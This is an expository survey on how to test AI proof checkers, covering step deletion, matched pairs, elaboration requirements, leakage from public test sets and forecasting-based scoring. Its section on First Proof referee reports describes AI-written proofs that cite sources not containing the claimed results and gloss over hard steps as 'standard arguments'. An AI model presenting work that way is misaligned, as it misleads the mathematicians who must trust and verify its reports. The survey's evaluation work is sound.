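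A turning point is only meaningful if the checker is consistent, and models often aren't. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reports that GPT-5 rejected a step in one formal proof because the step removed a double negation without a separate line, but accepted a step with the same omission in another proof. Researchers would therefore need several verdicts on each version.

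Anyone who builds a test by deleting steps also has to decide which verdict is right after a deletion. *LeanTutor* (2026) makes incorrect proofs for its PeanoBench dataset by deleting one step from a correct proof, usually near the end. But Mahdavi and colleagues published a grading prompt that deducts one point for a skipped step if the step follows without much reasoning, and passes any solution that scores at least 5 out of 7. Many of PeanoBench's "incorrect" proofs might pass under those rules.

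A third label for incomplete proofs avoids some of this trouble. For *LeanSide* (2026), experts reviewed 137 proofs from user studies and found 56 fully correct and 57 with at least one wrong step. The other 24 contained only correct steps but were incomplete. With two labels, the experts would have had to count those 24 as either correct or wrong.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) removes one to three steps from chains of reasoning and trains a model to find where they were and write them back in, rather than give a verdict. It leaves about a fifth of the chains intact so that the model also learns when nothing is missing. The data wasn't built to test checkers, but a test could use intact proofs in the same way.

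A checker that scores each written step separately may not notice a deleted step, because the remaining steps can all be correct. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) use such a scorer in *From Proof to Program* and warn that it can miss shortcuts where a model replaces a derivation with a program's output. Some evidence also suggests that weaker checkers forgive too much. Petrov and colleagues reviewed 17 solutions on which their verifier and GPT-5.4 disagreed, and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 13. Many of the solutions that their verifier wrongly accepted were incomplete but on the right track.

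The main weakness of staged deletion is that every version in the table, including "Clear", can be completed by restoring the deleted steps. A checker that only counted lines could match the experts' turning points without understanding any mathematics. The test therefore measures how strict a checker is, but it can't show whether the checker would notice a false claim.

### Restoring deleted steps in formal logic

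A program can check whether a model has correctly filled a gap in a formal proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark, ProofGrid, tests models this way in propositional logic. They took 200 correct proofs, removed between 30% and 99% of each, and asked models to write the missing parts.

In one example, the proof establishes "A and E" and "if E then D" before the gap, and the gap has to end with D. Two lines fill it. The first derives E from "A and E", and the second derives D from E and "if E then D". Any filling counts as correct if the completed proof reaches its conclusion. The program allows small errors, such as missing outer brackets.

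The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 94% of these proofs, and GPT-4o completed 1%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou then gave four strong models 50 longer proofs, with a median of 399 lines and 45 gaps. They also had the same models check a separate set of 50 long proofs, where a rejection counted only if the model identified the first error:

| Model | Short proofs completed | Long proofs completed | Long proofs judged correctly |
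|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | not tested | 51% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 35% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 25% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 0% | 65% |

The gaps in the long proofs are mostly easy, and GPT-5.4 typically filled each one with a single line. But small chances of failure add up again, so a model with an independent 98.5% chance of filling each of 45 gaps would complete only about half of the proofs.

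The model that was best at completing long proofs was the worst at checking them, and the best checker was the worst at completing them. With 50 proofs in each set, the margins of error are about 13 points, so the exact order is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 also failed to return a meaningful answer for about half of the long proofs with gaps, so its score of zero partly reflects trouble with the format. Still, these results are a reason not to substitute gap-filling scores for checking scores.

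In ProofGrid, most models did worse at filling gaps than at writing short proofs from scratch. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 94% of the proofs in the basic writing task but completed 75% of the ones with gaps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that this is because a model filling gaps has to work out and follow the proof author's plan instead of choosing its own strategy. In ProofGap, by contrast, single gaps were much easier than whole exercises, probably because the exercises are hard to prove from scratch and each gap comes with a precise goal.

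ProofGrid isn't quite a staged deletion test. Each proof appears with one set of gaps rather than at several stages, and longer proofs tend to have a smaller share removed. The models also never have to reject anything. In a related task, models had to restore hidden formulas and rule names in 300 proofs, or return an empty answer if they thought this was impossible. Every proof could be restored, but GPT-4o returned an empty answer 222 times.

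### Matched pairs

The mix of valid and invalid proofs can greatly affect how accurate a checker appears. Arkoudas and Batzoglou planted an error in only 9 of the 50 long proofs that the models checked, so a checker that called every proof correct would have been right 82% of the time. The best of the four models was right 69% of the time, even when judged on its verdict alone.

A matched-pair test gives no credit for such a habit. Researchers write two nearly identical sketches, of which only one can be completed along the author's lines. The checker sees them in separate conversations and scores a point only if it accepts the good one and rejects the bad one. For example:

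> Suppose √6 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 6b², so 6 divides a² and therefore a. Write a = 6c. Then b² = 6c², so 6 divides b too, a contradiction.

> Suppose √12 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 12b², so 12 divides a² and therefore a. Write a = 12c. Then b² = 12c², so 12 divides b too, a contradiction.

The first sketch is fine. If 6 divides a², then 2 and 3 both divide a², and since they are prime, they both divide a, so 6 does too. The same step fails for 12, because 12 divides 6² = 36 but not 6. Both theorems are true, so a checker that judges only the theorem gives both sketches the same verdict and gets no point.

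Suppose there are 200 pairs. A checker that tosses a coin for each sketch gets both verdicts right with a probability of 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%, which is 50 pairs on average. The standard error, which measures how much the score typically varies by chance, is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 points. A coin-tosser will therefore usually score between 19% and 31%. Here is how it compares with some other checkers:

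| Checker | Single verdicts right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% on average | 25% on average |
| Accepts every good sketch, rejects 60% of bad ones | 80% | 60% |
| Right 80% of the time on each sketch, independently | 80% on average | 64% on average |

A score well below 25% means that the checker usually gives both sketches the same verdict. Showing the sketches side by side would make the test easier, because the checker could see immediately which detail matters.

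To build a pair, researchers can find a step that depends on one detail, such as a number or a hypothesis, delete its proof, and change the detail in a copy so that the step fails. The sentence about fₙ already provides a pair, with a = 1 in one sketch and a = 2 in the other. The answer key should contain a proof of the step for the good sketch and a counterexample for the bad one, so that the labels don't depend on anyone's taste. Researchers must also ask the checker whether the gap can be filled, not whether the author should have written more. Otherwise a strict checker could reasonably reject both sketches.

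A checker can still sometimes tell which sketch in a pair is bad without checking the reasoning. If the bad sketch always has the larger number, a checker can score 100% by rejecting sketches with large numbers. Including a pair with √12 and √30 would help prevent this, because 30 = 2 × 3 × 5, so the sketch for √30 is the one that works. If a language model edits only the bad sketches, its wording may reveal which ones they are, so it should rewrite both. A checker may also recognize the good sketch from a textbook.

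To look for clues they missed, researchers can train a simple program on half of the pairs, using only features such as length, vocabulary and the size of the numbers. If the program scores far above 25% on the other half, the pairs need more work.

Matched pairs are also hard to make for research mathematics, where changing one hypothesis may affect every later page. Since each bad sketch needs a known counterexample, the test will contain few of the gaps that experts find hardest to judge.

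### Making the checker write the argument

A checker that gives only a verdict can be right by luck. In a required-elaboration test, it gets credit for accepting a proof only if it writes out the missing arguments, and credit for rejecting one only if it identifies a specific flaw.

The second requirement alone lowers scores considerably. On 300 short ProofGrid proofs, half of them correct, GPT-4o gave the right verdict 51% of the time but scored 23% when it also had to identify the first error. OpenAI's o3 fell from 92% to 82%. GPT-4.1 rejected one correct proof, but its long description of the supposed error concluded that the proof was correct. Kong and colleagues found a similar drop on VerifierBench when they graded the checkers' reasons.

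Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) require a milder form of elaboration in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. A language model rewrites the proof as modules in ordinary language, each with its premises, conclusion and proof. It then checks each module separately, and a further step selects the objections that matter, given a description of how strict the user wants to be.

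In one olympiad proof, an earlier lemma states that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later module uses the lemma as if it implied that all nonzero elements of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. Writing the premise next to the step that uses it makes the mismatch easy to see. On Hard2Verify, this method and a direct reading of the proof both found about 90% of the wrong steps, but this method raised fewer false alarms.

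### Twenty-one research proofs

The most demanding version comes from Yifeng Sun, an independent researcher, in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*. Sun's agent splits a proof into small steps and tries to elaborate each one, keeping its conclusion and its line of argument. It has to sort everything it uses into three sources of justification:

- Local context is what the proof itself has established or assumed and can still use at that point. An assumption for one case, for example, no longer applies once that case is finished.
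- Global knowledge is any nontrivial result from outside the proof. The agent has to write down the exact statement, give a proof or a precise source, and explain why it applies.
- Background theory is what everyone takes for granted, such as basic logic and arithmetic.

In the step "a² is even, so a is even", the local context is that a is a whole number and a² is even. The global knowledge is that a whole number with an even square is even. In the sketch about √12, the agent would have to write down the rule that 12 divides a whenever 12 divides a², and then find a source for it, but no source exists because the rule is false.

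Every step starts as open. It becomes verified when the elaboration is complete and every outside result has support, and flawed only if the agent can point to a definite error, such as a false statement, an invalid inference or a misapplied theorem. The agent then investigates the supposed flaw again and changes the step back to open if the objection doesn't hold up. It can also split a step that is too coarse.

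A step therefore doesn't count as flawed just because the agent fails to fill a gap, which is the right rule. The agent accepts a proof only if it verifies every step. But it rejects a proof either when it confirms a flaw or when it makes no progress in five consecutive rounds, so a user who sees only "rejected" can't tell whether the agent found an error or got stuck.

Sun tested the agent on 21 proofs of problems from First Proof. All came from AI systems, and experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. Nine of the valid proofs came from Aletheia, an AI research agent, and two from OpenAI. Sun compared the agent with three simpler methods, all using GPT-5.4. One was a plain prompt. The second ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with instructions to read the whole proof strictly, sentence by sentence. The third also used Codex and recorded open, verified and flawed steps, but didn't have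 to sort its justifications. These are averages over three runs:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex, separate steps | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Only Sun's agent rejected all ten invalid proofs. A rejection counted only if the method also found an offending step. This is a good result, but a checker that misses one flawed proof in seven on average would still catch all ten about 21% of the time.

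Sun calls the constraints on justification indispensable, but the table doesn't support that. The method without them judged the same number of proofs correctly, accepting one more valid proof and rejecting one fewer invalid proof. The evidence for working step by step is somewhat better, since both step-by-step methods judged two more proofs correctly than the plain prompt did.

The difference came from one invalid proof, Aletheia's answer 7A. It relies on the Euler characteristic, which for a polyhedron is the number of corners minus edges plus faces. If one finite shape covers another twice, it has twice as many of each, so its Euler characteristic is also doubled. The proof uses a similar rule for infinite shapes, where the rule can fail. All three simpler methods accepted the proof in every run.

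Sun then tested a shortened version of 7A, with an assumption added to remove a distraction. The agent rejected it in nine of ten runs. In the other run, it marked the bad step as verified on its first pass. In the rejections where it called the step flawed, the agent said the step contradicted something the proof had already established. That is a poor reason, because a proof by contradiction is supposed to reach conflicting statements. So even an agent that has to exhibit a flaw can reject a bad step for a poor reason.

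### Rejections caused by unwritten conventions

The three valid proofs that the agent rejected all depend on something specialists leave unsaid.

One is Aletheia's answer 7B, about subgroups of a real semisimple Lie group, a kind of continuous symmetry group. Specialists on this problem assume such groups are linear, meaning their elements can be written as matrices, but the general definition doesn't guarantee this. The agent didn't add the assumption and couldn't complete the proof without it.

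The other two, 10A and 10B, concern a positive semidefinite matrix, which can have zeros on its diagonal, as in the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The proofs need to invert the diagonal entries, so none of them can be zero. Experts assume the entries are positive because they normally are in this kind of application.

The second look at each supposed flaw didn't catch this, even though Sun designed it partly to dismiss objections based on standard conventions. Dismissing an objection only reopens the step. If the agent doesn't know the convention, it still can't verify the step, and it rejects the proof after five rounds without progress.

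When Sun supplied the linearity assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the agent accepted 7B. This suggests that the convention was the main obstacle, but the sketch may also have helped. Supplying only the assumption would have been a cleaner test.

### A perfect score from one prompt

Sun also asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". With this one-line prompt, Gemini judged all 21 proofs correctly, three more than the agent.

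Sun doesn't conclude that the short prompt is the better method. First Proof's problems, solutions and expert comments are public, and Google may have trained Gemini on them, directly or indirectly. If so, Gemini could recognize a correct approach without checking the technical conditions it depends on.

Leakage is plausible because Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected only 49% of the invalid proofs on VerifierBench. At that rate, it would reject ten out of ten invalid proofs less than once in a thousand tries. But the prompts and proofs were different, and a prompt that asks for flaws may work better. A checker that is right 90% of the time would also get all 21 proofs right about once in nine tries without leakage.

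The same doubt applies to the agent. Sun discarded and repeated any run whose log mentioned First Proof, which would catch an agent that looked up the answers but not GPT-5.4 using something it had learned in training. New proofs would help. Matched pairs made from these 21 would also help, because a model that only remembers that a certain route is correct would probably also accept a copy in which one changed condition breaks the argument.

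### When the checker replaces the argument

Required elaboration creates a problem of its own, because a capable checker can supply an argument that has nothing to do with the author's. Suppose it has to justify the claim in the second sketch that 12 divides a. It could write:

> Since a² = 12b², 3 divides a. Write a = 3d. Then 3d² = 4b², so 3 divides b too, which contradicts lowest terms. Anything follows from a contradiction, so 12 divides a.

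Every step is correct, and the sketch is now part of a complete proof. But the checker's addition proves on its own that √12 is irrational, and the author's reason is still wrong. The check therefore verifies the theorem but gives no evidence about whether the author's argument is sound.

If the author gave no reason for a step, the checker has to supply one. This is harmless as long as the supplied reason uses only what the author has established and doesn't make the rest of the proof redundant. If the author did give a reason, the checker should report separately whether the claim holds and whether the stated reason supports it. For the claim about 12, it should report that the claim holds only because the assumptions are contradictory, and that the stated reason doesn't support it.

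Sun's instructions forbid the agent to verify a step by replacing its inference with a different argument. But in the run that accepted 7B, the agent closed one gap by replacing an indirect justification with a more exact one from the literature, and closed another with its own four-step argument. It is unclear whether the replaced justification was the author's or one of the agent's earlier attempts. A rule in a prompt is weak protection if nobody compares the elaboration with the original.

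Other systems have some safeguards. Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that their rewritten proofs can be unfaithful, and have a model compare each one with the original and repair the differences. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which formalizes proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, first splits the text into single assertions and turns each into a Lean claim without a proof. A model then proves each claim separately. A script also checks the propositions that Euclid cites, with seven exceptions in Book III.

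Even this might not expose the fault in the sketch about √12. Lean accepts any claim that follows from contradictory assumptions, so it would accept "12 divides a". The fault would show only if the author's rule about 12 were stated as a separate lemma.

### Whether the checker may question the author

A short exchange with the author might have corrected all three of the agent's wrong rejections. The author could easily answer "Is the group linear?" and "Are the diagonal entries positive?" Sun similarly suggests an agent that asks human experts when it meets a serious ambiguity.

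Without such help, the checker has to guess. *Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language* (2026) notes that spelling out a proof may involve inferring what the author meant. One of its safeguards lets a language model choose only from readings that fixed rules have produced. This stops the model from inventing a reading, but it can still choose the wrong one.

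The argument against letting the checker ask questions is that the author's answers may repair the proof. If the checker asks why 12 divides a and the author replies with the argument about 3, the checker is no longer judging the original text.

A sensible rule would let the checker ask what the author means but not why a step is true. The checker could ask "Does 'ring' include an identity here?" but not "Why is this sequence bounded?", because working that out is the checker's job. Experts could write the answers in advance so that every checker gets the same ones. Researchers could then run the test with and without questions. Wrong rejections that disappear when questions are allowed were probably due to conventions, and the rest need another explanation.

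## Tests on real papers and research proofs

When researchers delete a step from a proof, they know exactly what is missing, but they can't be sure that a specialist would leave such a gap. Published papers contain gaps that specialists did leave, along with mistakes that authors and referees overlooked, and many people want AI systems to check these papers. However, nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with them, which is a drawback when using them as test material.

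### Why the labels are incomplete

If a checker reports that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows the calculation, a mathematician can confirm it in a few minutes. If the checker reports no errors, either the paper is correct or the checker missed an error that everyone else has missed too.

This makes precision, the share of a checker's objections that are right, fairly easy to measure. Someone just has to look at each objection. Recall, the share of real errors that the checker finds, is harder to measure because it requires a set of known errors.

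In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. That is a precision of 100%, but a checker whose flags are right only 55% of the time would also get five out of five about once in 20 tries. Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

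Scoring a checker against a list of known errors can distort both its precision and its recall. Suppose a paper has four errors, and its author has acknowledged one. A checker reports that error, two of the others, and two false alarms. Its real precision is 3/5 and its real recall is 3/4. If only the acknowledged error counts as correct, its precision is 1/5 and its recall is 1/1.

### Errors that authors have acknowledged

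*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, an early benchmark of this kind built from 83 papers with 91 errors. Their authors had either withdrawn the papers or admitted the errors on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. The papers come from ten fields. Only 37 of the errors are in equations or proofs, and 27 are duplicated images.

The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, with a precision of 6.1%, which works out to about 300 objections that matched nothing on the list, or three to four per paper. Son and colleagues counted all of these as false alarms because their case studies suggested that the models were very unlikely to have found additional errors. If any of the objections were correct, o3's true precision was higher than 6.1%.

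o3 was much better at mathematics than its overall score suggests. Given four attempts, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs, and none of the duplicated images. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 36.4% of the errors in equations and proofs, and the other four models in that comparison found less than 5%. Experts who reviewed the models' answers noticed that they failed to follow some calculations when the paper didn't spell out the derivation, and that they overlooked conventions of the field. Those are problems with gaps. SPOT's results date from May 2025 and say little about current models.

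Barkallah and colleagues built a newer set using only mathematics. It contains 109 errors from 100 arXiv papers whose authors had posted a revision and named the lemma or theorem they were correcting. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, still missed about 40% of the errors when the researchers pooled its objections from eight readings of each paper, both when it read the proof directly and when they used their method of rewriting the proof as modules. The modules did somewhat better.

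The labels give only the location of each error, so a checker can get credit for naming the right lemma for the wrong reason. They also count repairable and fatal gaps the same way, as one error each. For example, one author wrote that the corrected lemma left the main results unchanged, while another wrote that the faulty lemma affects the main result, which may or may not be true.

Known errors are also a biased sample, since somebody had to notice them. If AI checkers tend to miss the same errors as people, their recall on known errors will be higher than their recall on all errors. Because the corrected versions are public, a newer model may also have seen them in training.

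### Searching for counterexamples to theorems

Researchers can avoid relying on old corrections by looking for errors nobody has reported. In October 2026, MathArena, the project that tests models on recent competitions, published a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems of arXiv papers and searched for explicit counterexamples. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, summarized the results for Proofs and Prompts:

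| Result | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear, but the literal statement fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |

Gehrunger writes that each counterexample was "verified and classified by severity" but does not say whether people or models did this. The post also describes the major errors as ones the model reported. Until authors or other experts confirm these errors, 6% is best read as the rate of reported major errors.

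Verifying a counterexample often takes only a calculation, but classifying it requires knowing what the author meant. For example, a model could refute a theorem in commutative algebra with a ring that has no identity, but a specialist would consider the counterexample unimportant. The share of older papers that contain an error is 6%, 36% or 64%, depending on which rows of the table count as errors.

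The fall in major errors is probably not due to chance. At the earlier rate, about eight of the 137 newer papers would have had a major error, and there would be two or fewer only about 1% of the time. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. More of the recent papers may also be partly AI-generated, and errors in AI-generated arguments may be harder for models to detect. There has also been more time for someone to publish corrections to the older papers, and the model could have been trained on those corrections.

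This method tests only the statement of a theorem, so the model can search for a counterexample without reading the proof. If the theorem is true, the search will find nothing, however bad the proof is. One of the five mistakes Castillo-Ramirez found was in the proof of a theorem that may well be true. Castillo-Ramirez had co-written the paper, published in 2023, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof described some maps incorrectly but that the theorem still seemed to hold. The co-author had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier. A search for counterexamples to the theorem would presumably have missed it.

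Some false theorems have no explicit counterexample either. For example, no single graph can refute "some graph of this kind has no short path", because refuting it means showing that every graph of this kind has a short path.

Researchers could test the proofs more directly by running the same search on every lemma and intermediate claim. For the functions fₙ with a = 3/2, this might reveal that the uniform bound is false even though the integrals tend to 0. The search still wouldn't detect an invalid argument for a true claim.

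### How mathematicians graded AI research proofs

In June 2026, First Proof had mathematicians read research proofs written by AI systems to find out whether the arguments worked. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems had 24 hours to solve them without human help.

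The systems produced 39 solutions, one short of the full 40 because of a technical failure. Two or three referees, who didn't know which system had written a solution, graded each one as a journal would. The editors then reached these decisions:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
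| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The first two columns count as passes, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The Princeton team reported that timeouts had corrupted some of its runs.

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them that a solution with an error or gap needs only minor revision if the referee is so confident a knowledgeable mathematician could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction.

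This is a sensible rule for gaps because the referee can apply it without writing out the missing steps. But the referee has to judge how routine the repair is, which depends on what the referee knows. A "minor revision" also doesn't always mean that the proof has a gap. All three referees of one correct solution asked for minor revisions because it didn't cite closely related work.

### What the referees wrote about omitted steps

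Abouzaid and colleagues describe a recurring complaint in the reports that the AI systems wrote out the routine parts in great detail but skipped over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that didn't contain the result. Specialists normally skip the routine parts and write out the hard ones. This supports the suspicion that benchmarks made from AI-written proofs contain the wrong mix of gaps.

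ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8, which is about abstract structures called matroids, had a gap that nobody could classify. The solution relied on a "fact" for which it cited two sources, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but after spending a lot of time on it, they had only some ideas for a proof. They debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution, and the editors rejected it. A benchmark would label this proof invalid, although the gap may well be repairable.

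ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the same problem covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph, and the referees agreed to reject it. Its solution to Problem 10, about operator algebras, also left out the main technical result and cited a paper without explaining how to apply it. The referees asked for major revisions to that solution. They knew that the approach works, although completing it takes substantial additional arguments. So the verdict on a gap can depend on whether the referee already knows a way to fill it.

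In Problem 3, about probability, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a key lemma to sources that don't contain it. The referees pointed out that even a slightly weaker version of the lemma would imply a form of an open conjecture, so filling this gap would mean solving an open problem. By contrast, a step that one referee found unclear in the UCLA system's solution to Problem 2 followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks, and the solution passed.

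Two of Momus's solutions were attempted proofs of false statements. Several of the problems here were questions, so a system could choose the wrong answer and then argue for it. This happens less often in benchmarks where each problem is a true theorem to prove.

### How much work the grading took

First Proof paid thirty experts to meet at Harvard for two days and grade the 39 solutions. That is up to 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half per solution, not counting the editors' work. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". The organizers had found some solutions from the first batch nearly impossible to vet, according to an article by the Harvard Mathematics Department.

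Producing the solutions was much cheaper. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions cost $117 in total. If each of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October took as long to referee as one of these solutions, one expert would need about 1,100 days, or more than four working years, to referee them all. It would probably take longer, since First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages and one of OpenAI's manuscripts is 62 pages long.

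Other researchers can reuse the referee reports to test AI checkers. Barkallah and colleagues, for example, took 16 of the solutions, 13 flawed and 3 correct, and extracted 24 errors from the reports. A checker gets credit only if it gives the right reason for an objection. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read the proofs directly and 66% when it used the researchers' modules, with a precision of about 77% in both cases. The difference is only about three errors. The researchers kept only solutions on which the referees agreed, so the test leaves out borderline cases, where gaps are hardest to judge.

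*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports a larger test, which uses 59 invalid and 35 valid First Proof solutions to compare two jobs for a checker. For each job, a model votes 15 times, either on whether to reject a whole solution or on whether one proposed error is substantial. Judging a single error is closer to what Castillo-Ramirez did with the five flags. But GPT-6 Astra, not a referee, decided which proposed errors were substantial, so the results for that job measure agreement with another model.

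### Negative marks for wrong proofs

The systems had improved by the third batch, in October 2026. ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to First Proof (2026). An entry built on Kimi K3, which anyone can download, solved none. Thirty reviewers again met for two days. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against combining the second and third batches into one success rate because they used different problems and scoring rules.

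The new rules gave each solution a correctness score from −1 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as correct, and a blank answer scored 0. A wrong proof could therefore score lower than a blank answer, which makes sense because someone has to read the proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, left five problems blank and got three of the other five right.

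Suppose a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. If a system estimates that its proof is correct with probability p, its expected score is 2p − 1, so it should submit the proof only if p is above one half. To do well, the system needs a realistic estimate of whether its proof is correct.

### An error found after release

Sometimes a proof can be labeled correct or incorrect soon after it appears, as when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each one and revised 14 other manuscripts. The revisions included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in frontier mathematics.

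Anyone who had run a checker on the manuscripts on October 6 and saved its verdicts could have compared them with the withdrawals a day later, but this would have been a weak test. The three withdrawals had a single cause, so they are closer to one test case than to three. A wrong sign is also an error in the written text rather than a gap in the proof. The other 705 manuscripts were unchanged after one day, but that is almost no evidence of whether they are correct.

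### Forecasting whether a proof will stand

A more systematic version would ask the checker, when a new paper appears, for a dated probability that the proof will stand. Researchers would later settle the question using a formal proof, a correction by the authors or expert consensus.

The score for each forecast is its squared error, also called the Brier score, where lower is better. The outcome counts as 1 if the proof stands and 0 if it fails. For a forecast of 0.9:

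- If the proof stands, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- If the proof fails, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

This rule rewards honesty. If a checker believes that a proof will stand with probability p but reports q, it expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q = p. If a checker's own probability is 0.9, its expected score is 0.09 if it reports 0.9, 0.10 if it reports 1, and 0.13 if it reports 0.7.

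Forecasts are useful for proofs with gaps because a checker that can't fill a gap can report a probability instead of choosing between "valid" and "invalid". It can report 0.6 when the missing step is plausible and 0.1 when it thinks the step would settle an open conjecture.

Problem 8 in First Proof's second batch had a similar forecast, made before the test. It gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60 to 70% chance of finding the right answer and construction, and a 40 to 50% chance of verifying it properly. None of the four systems passed. If we take 0.45 as the forecast probability that a given system would succeed, its score is 0.45² ≈ 0.20 for each failure. But the forecast was about AI systems in general, made before anyone had seen a proof, and one problem isn't enough to judge a forecaster.

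A low score can also be misleading if most proofs stand. Suppose that 6 of 100 papers fail:

| Forecaster | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gives every paper 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gives every paper 0.94 | 0.056 |
| Gives 10 suspicious papers 0.5 (5 fail) and the other 90 papers 0.99 (1 fails) | 0.035 |

The forecaster that gives every paper 0.94 without reading any of them still scores much better than 0.25. A checker should have to beat that forecaster's score. The forecaster in the last row does, but the one failure it missed accounts for more than a quarter of its total score, so a fair comparison needs many papers.

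### Delay and selection

Errors can take years to surface, and some never do. Castillo-Ramirez notes that journals rarely publish corrections and that many mistakes known to experts are never written down. Castillo-Ramirez would like each paper to have a public record of reported mistakes. Such a record would make forecasts easier to settle.

Without such a record, researchers might set a deadline and assume that every paper not corrected by then is sound. This rewards overconfidence. Suppose 10 of 100 papers have broken proofs, but readers expose only two of them before the deadline. A checker that correctly gives every paper a 0.9 probability of being sound has an average squared error of 0.026, while one that gives every paper 0.98 has a lower error of 0.020.

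Leaving the remaining papers unsettled causes the opposite problem. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proofs are sound and 100 are broken. People formalize 90 of the sound ones and find errors in 50 of the broken ones. Only 90 of the 140 settled proofs (64%) are sound, so a checker that correctly gave every paper a 0.9 probability of being sound looks far too optimistic.

The best solution is probably to choose a random sample of papers at the start and pay experts to decide whether each one is correct. At First Proof's rate, 200 short proofs would take about 300 days of expert time. Formal proofs could reduce that time, but only if they follow the author's argument. A formal refutation also needs checking against the paper, as the unconfirmed flags in Formal Papers show.

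Researchers should also keep the forecasts sealed until the papers are settled. If readers see that a checker gave a paper 0.2, they will look harder for errors in that paper than in one that got 0.95.

### Leakage

A forecast made before anyone knows the outcome can't be based on remembering it. This is a big advantage over public test sets such as the 21 First Proof proofs, which Gemini may have seen in training. Researchers would have to run the checker as soon as a paper appears, record the model version, and save the forecast where nobody can change it. A checker run a year later with web access could find the correction online.

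However, the model is old by the time the results are known. A forecast that GPT-6.1 Sol makes in 2026 may not be settled until 2028, when few people will still use the model. Researchers could instead test newer models on older papers whose errors became known only after the models' training ended, but there may not be many such papers.

A checker might also do well without examining the proof, for instance by giving higher probabilities to proofs by famous authors. Removing names would help, although a specialist's style and citations may still identify them. If authors have already run the same model on their drafts, as Gehrunger suspects many do, the remaining errors will mostly be ones it can't detect, and its forecasts will look worse than they would on unchecked drafts.

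### Whether a repaired proof has stood

People will also disagree about whether a revised manuscript stood or failed. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14. Suppose a checker had given each of the 17 a 0.9 probability of standing. If the revised manuscripts count as having stood, the checker's average squared error is (14 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/17, or about 0.15. If they count as having failed, it is 0.81. Neither rule is right for all 14, because updating a citation doesn't affect a proof, while repairing a proof may take a new idea.

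First Proof's test for minor revisions is a reasonable way to decide whether a proof stood. A proof that needed a fix would still count as having stood if experts were confident enough in the fix that nobody needed to review it. The researchers would have to announce this rule before the first forecast, and people who don't know the forecasts would have to apply it.

They should also have the checker give one probability that the theorem is true and another that the written argument works. With only one number, a checker can't report that a bad proof has a true conclusion. For the sketch about √12, a good checker would put the first probability near 1 and the second near 0.
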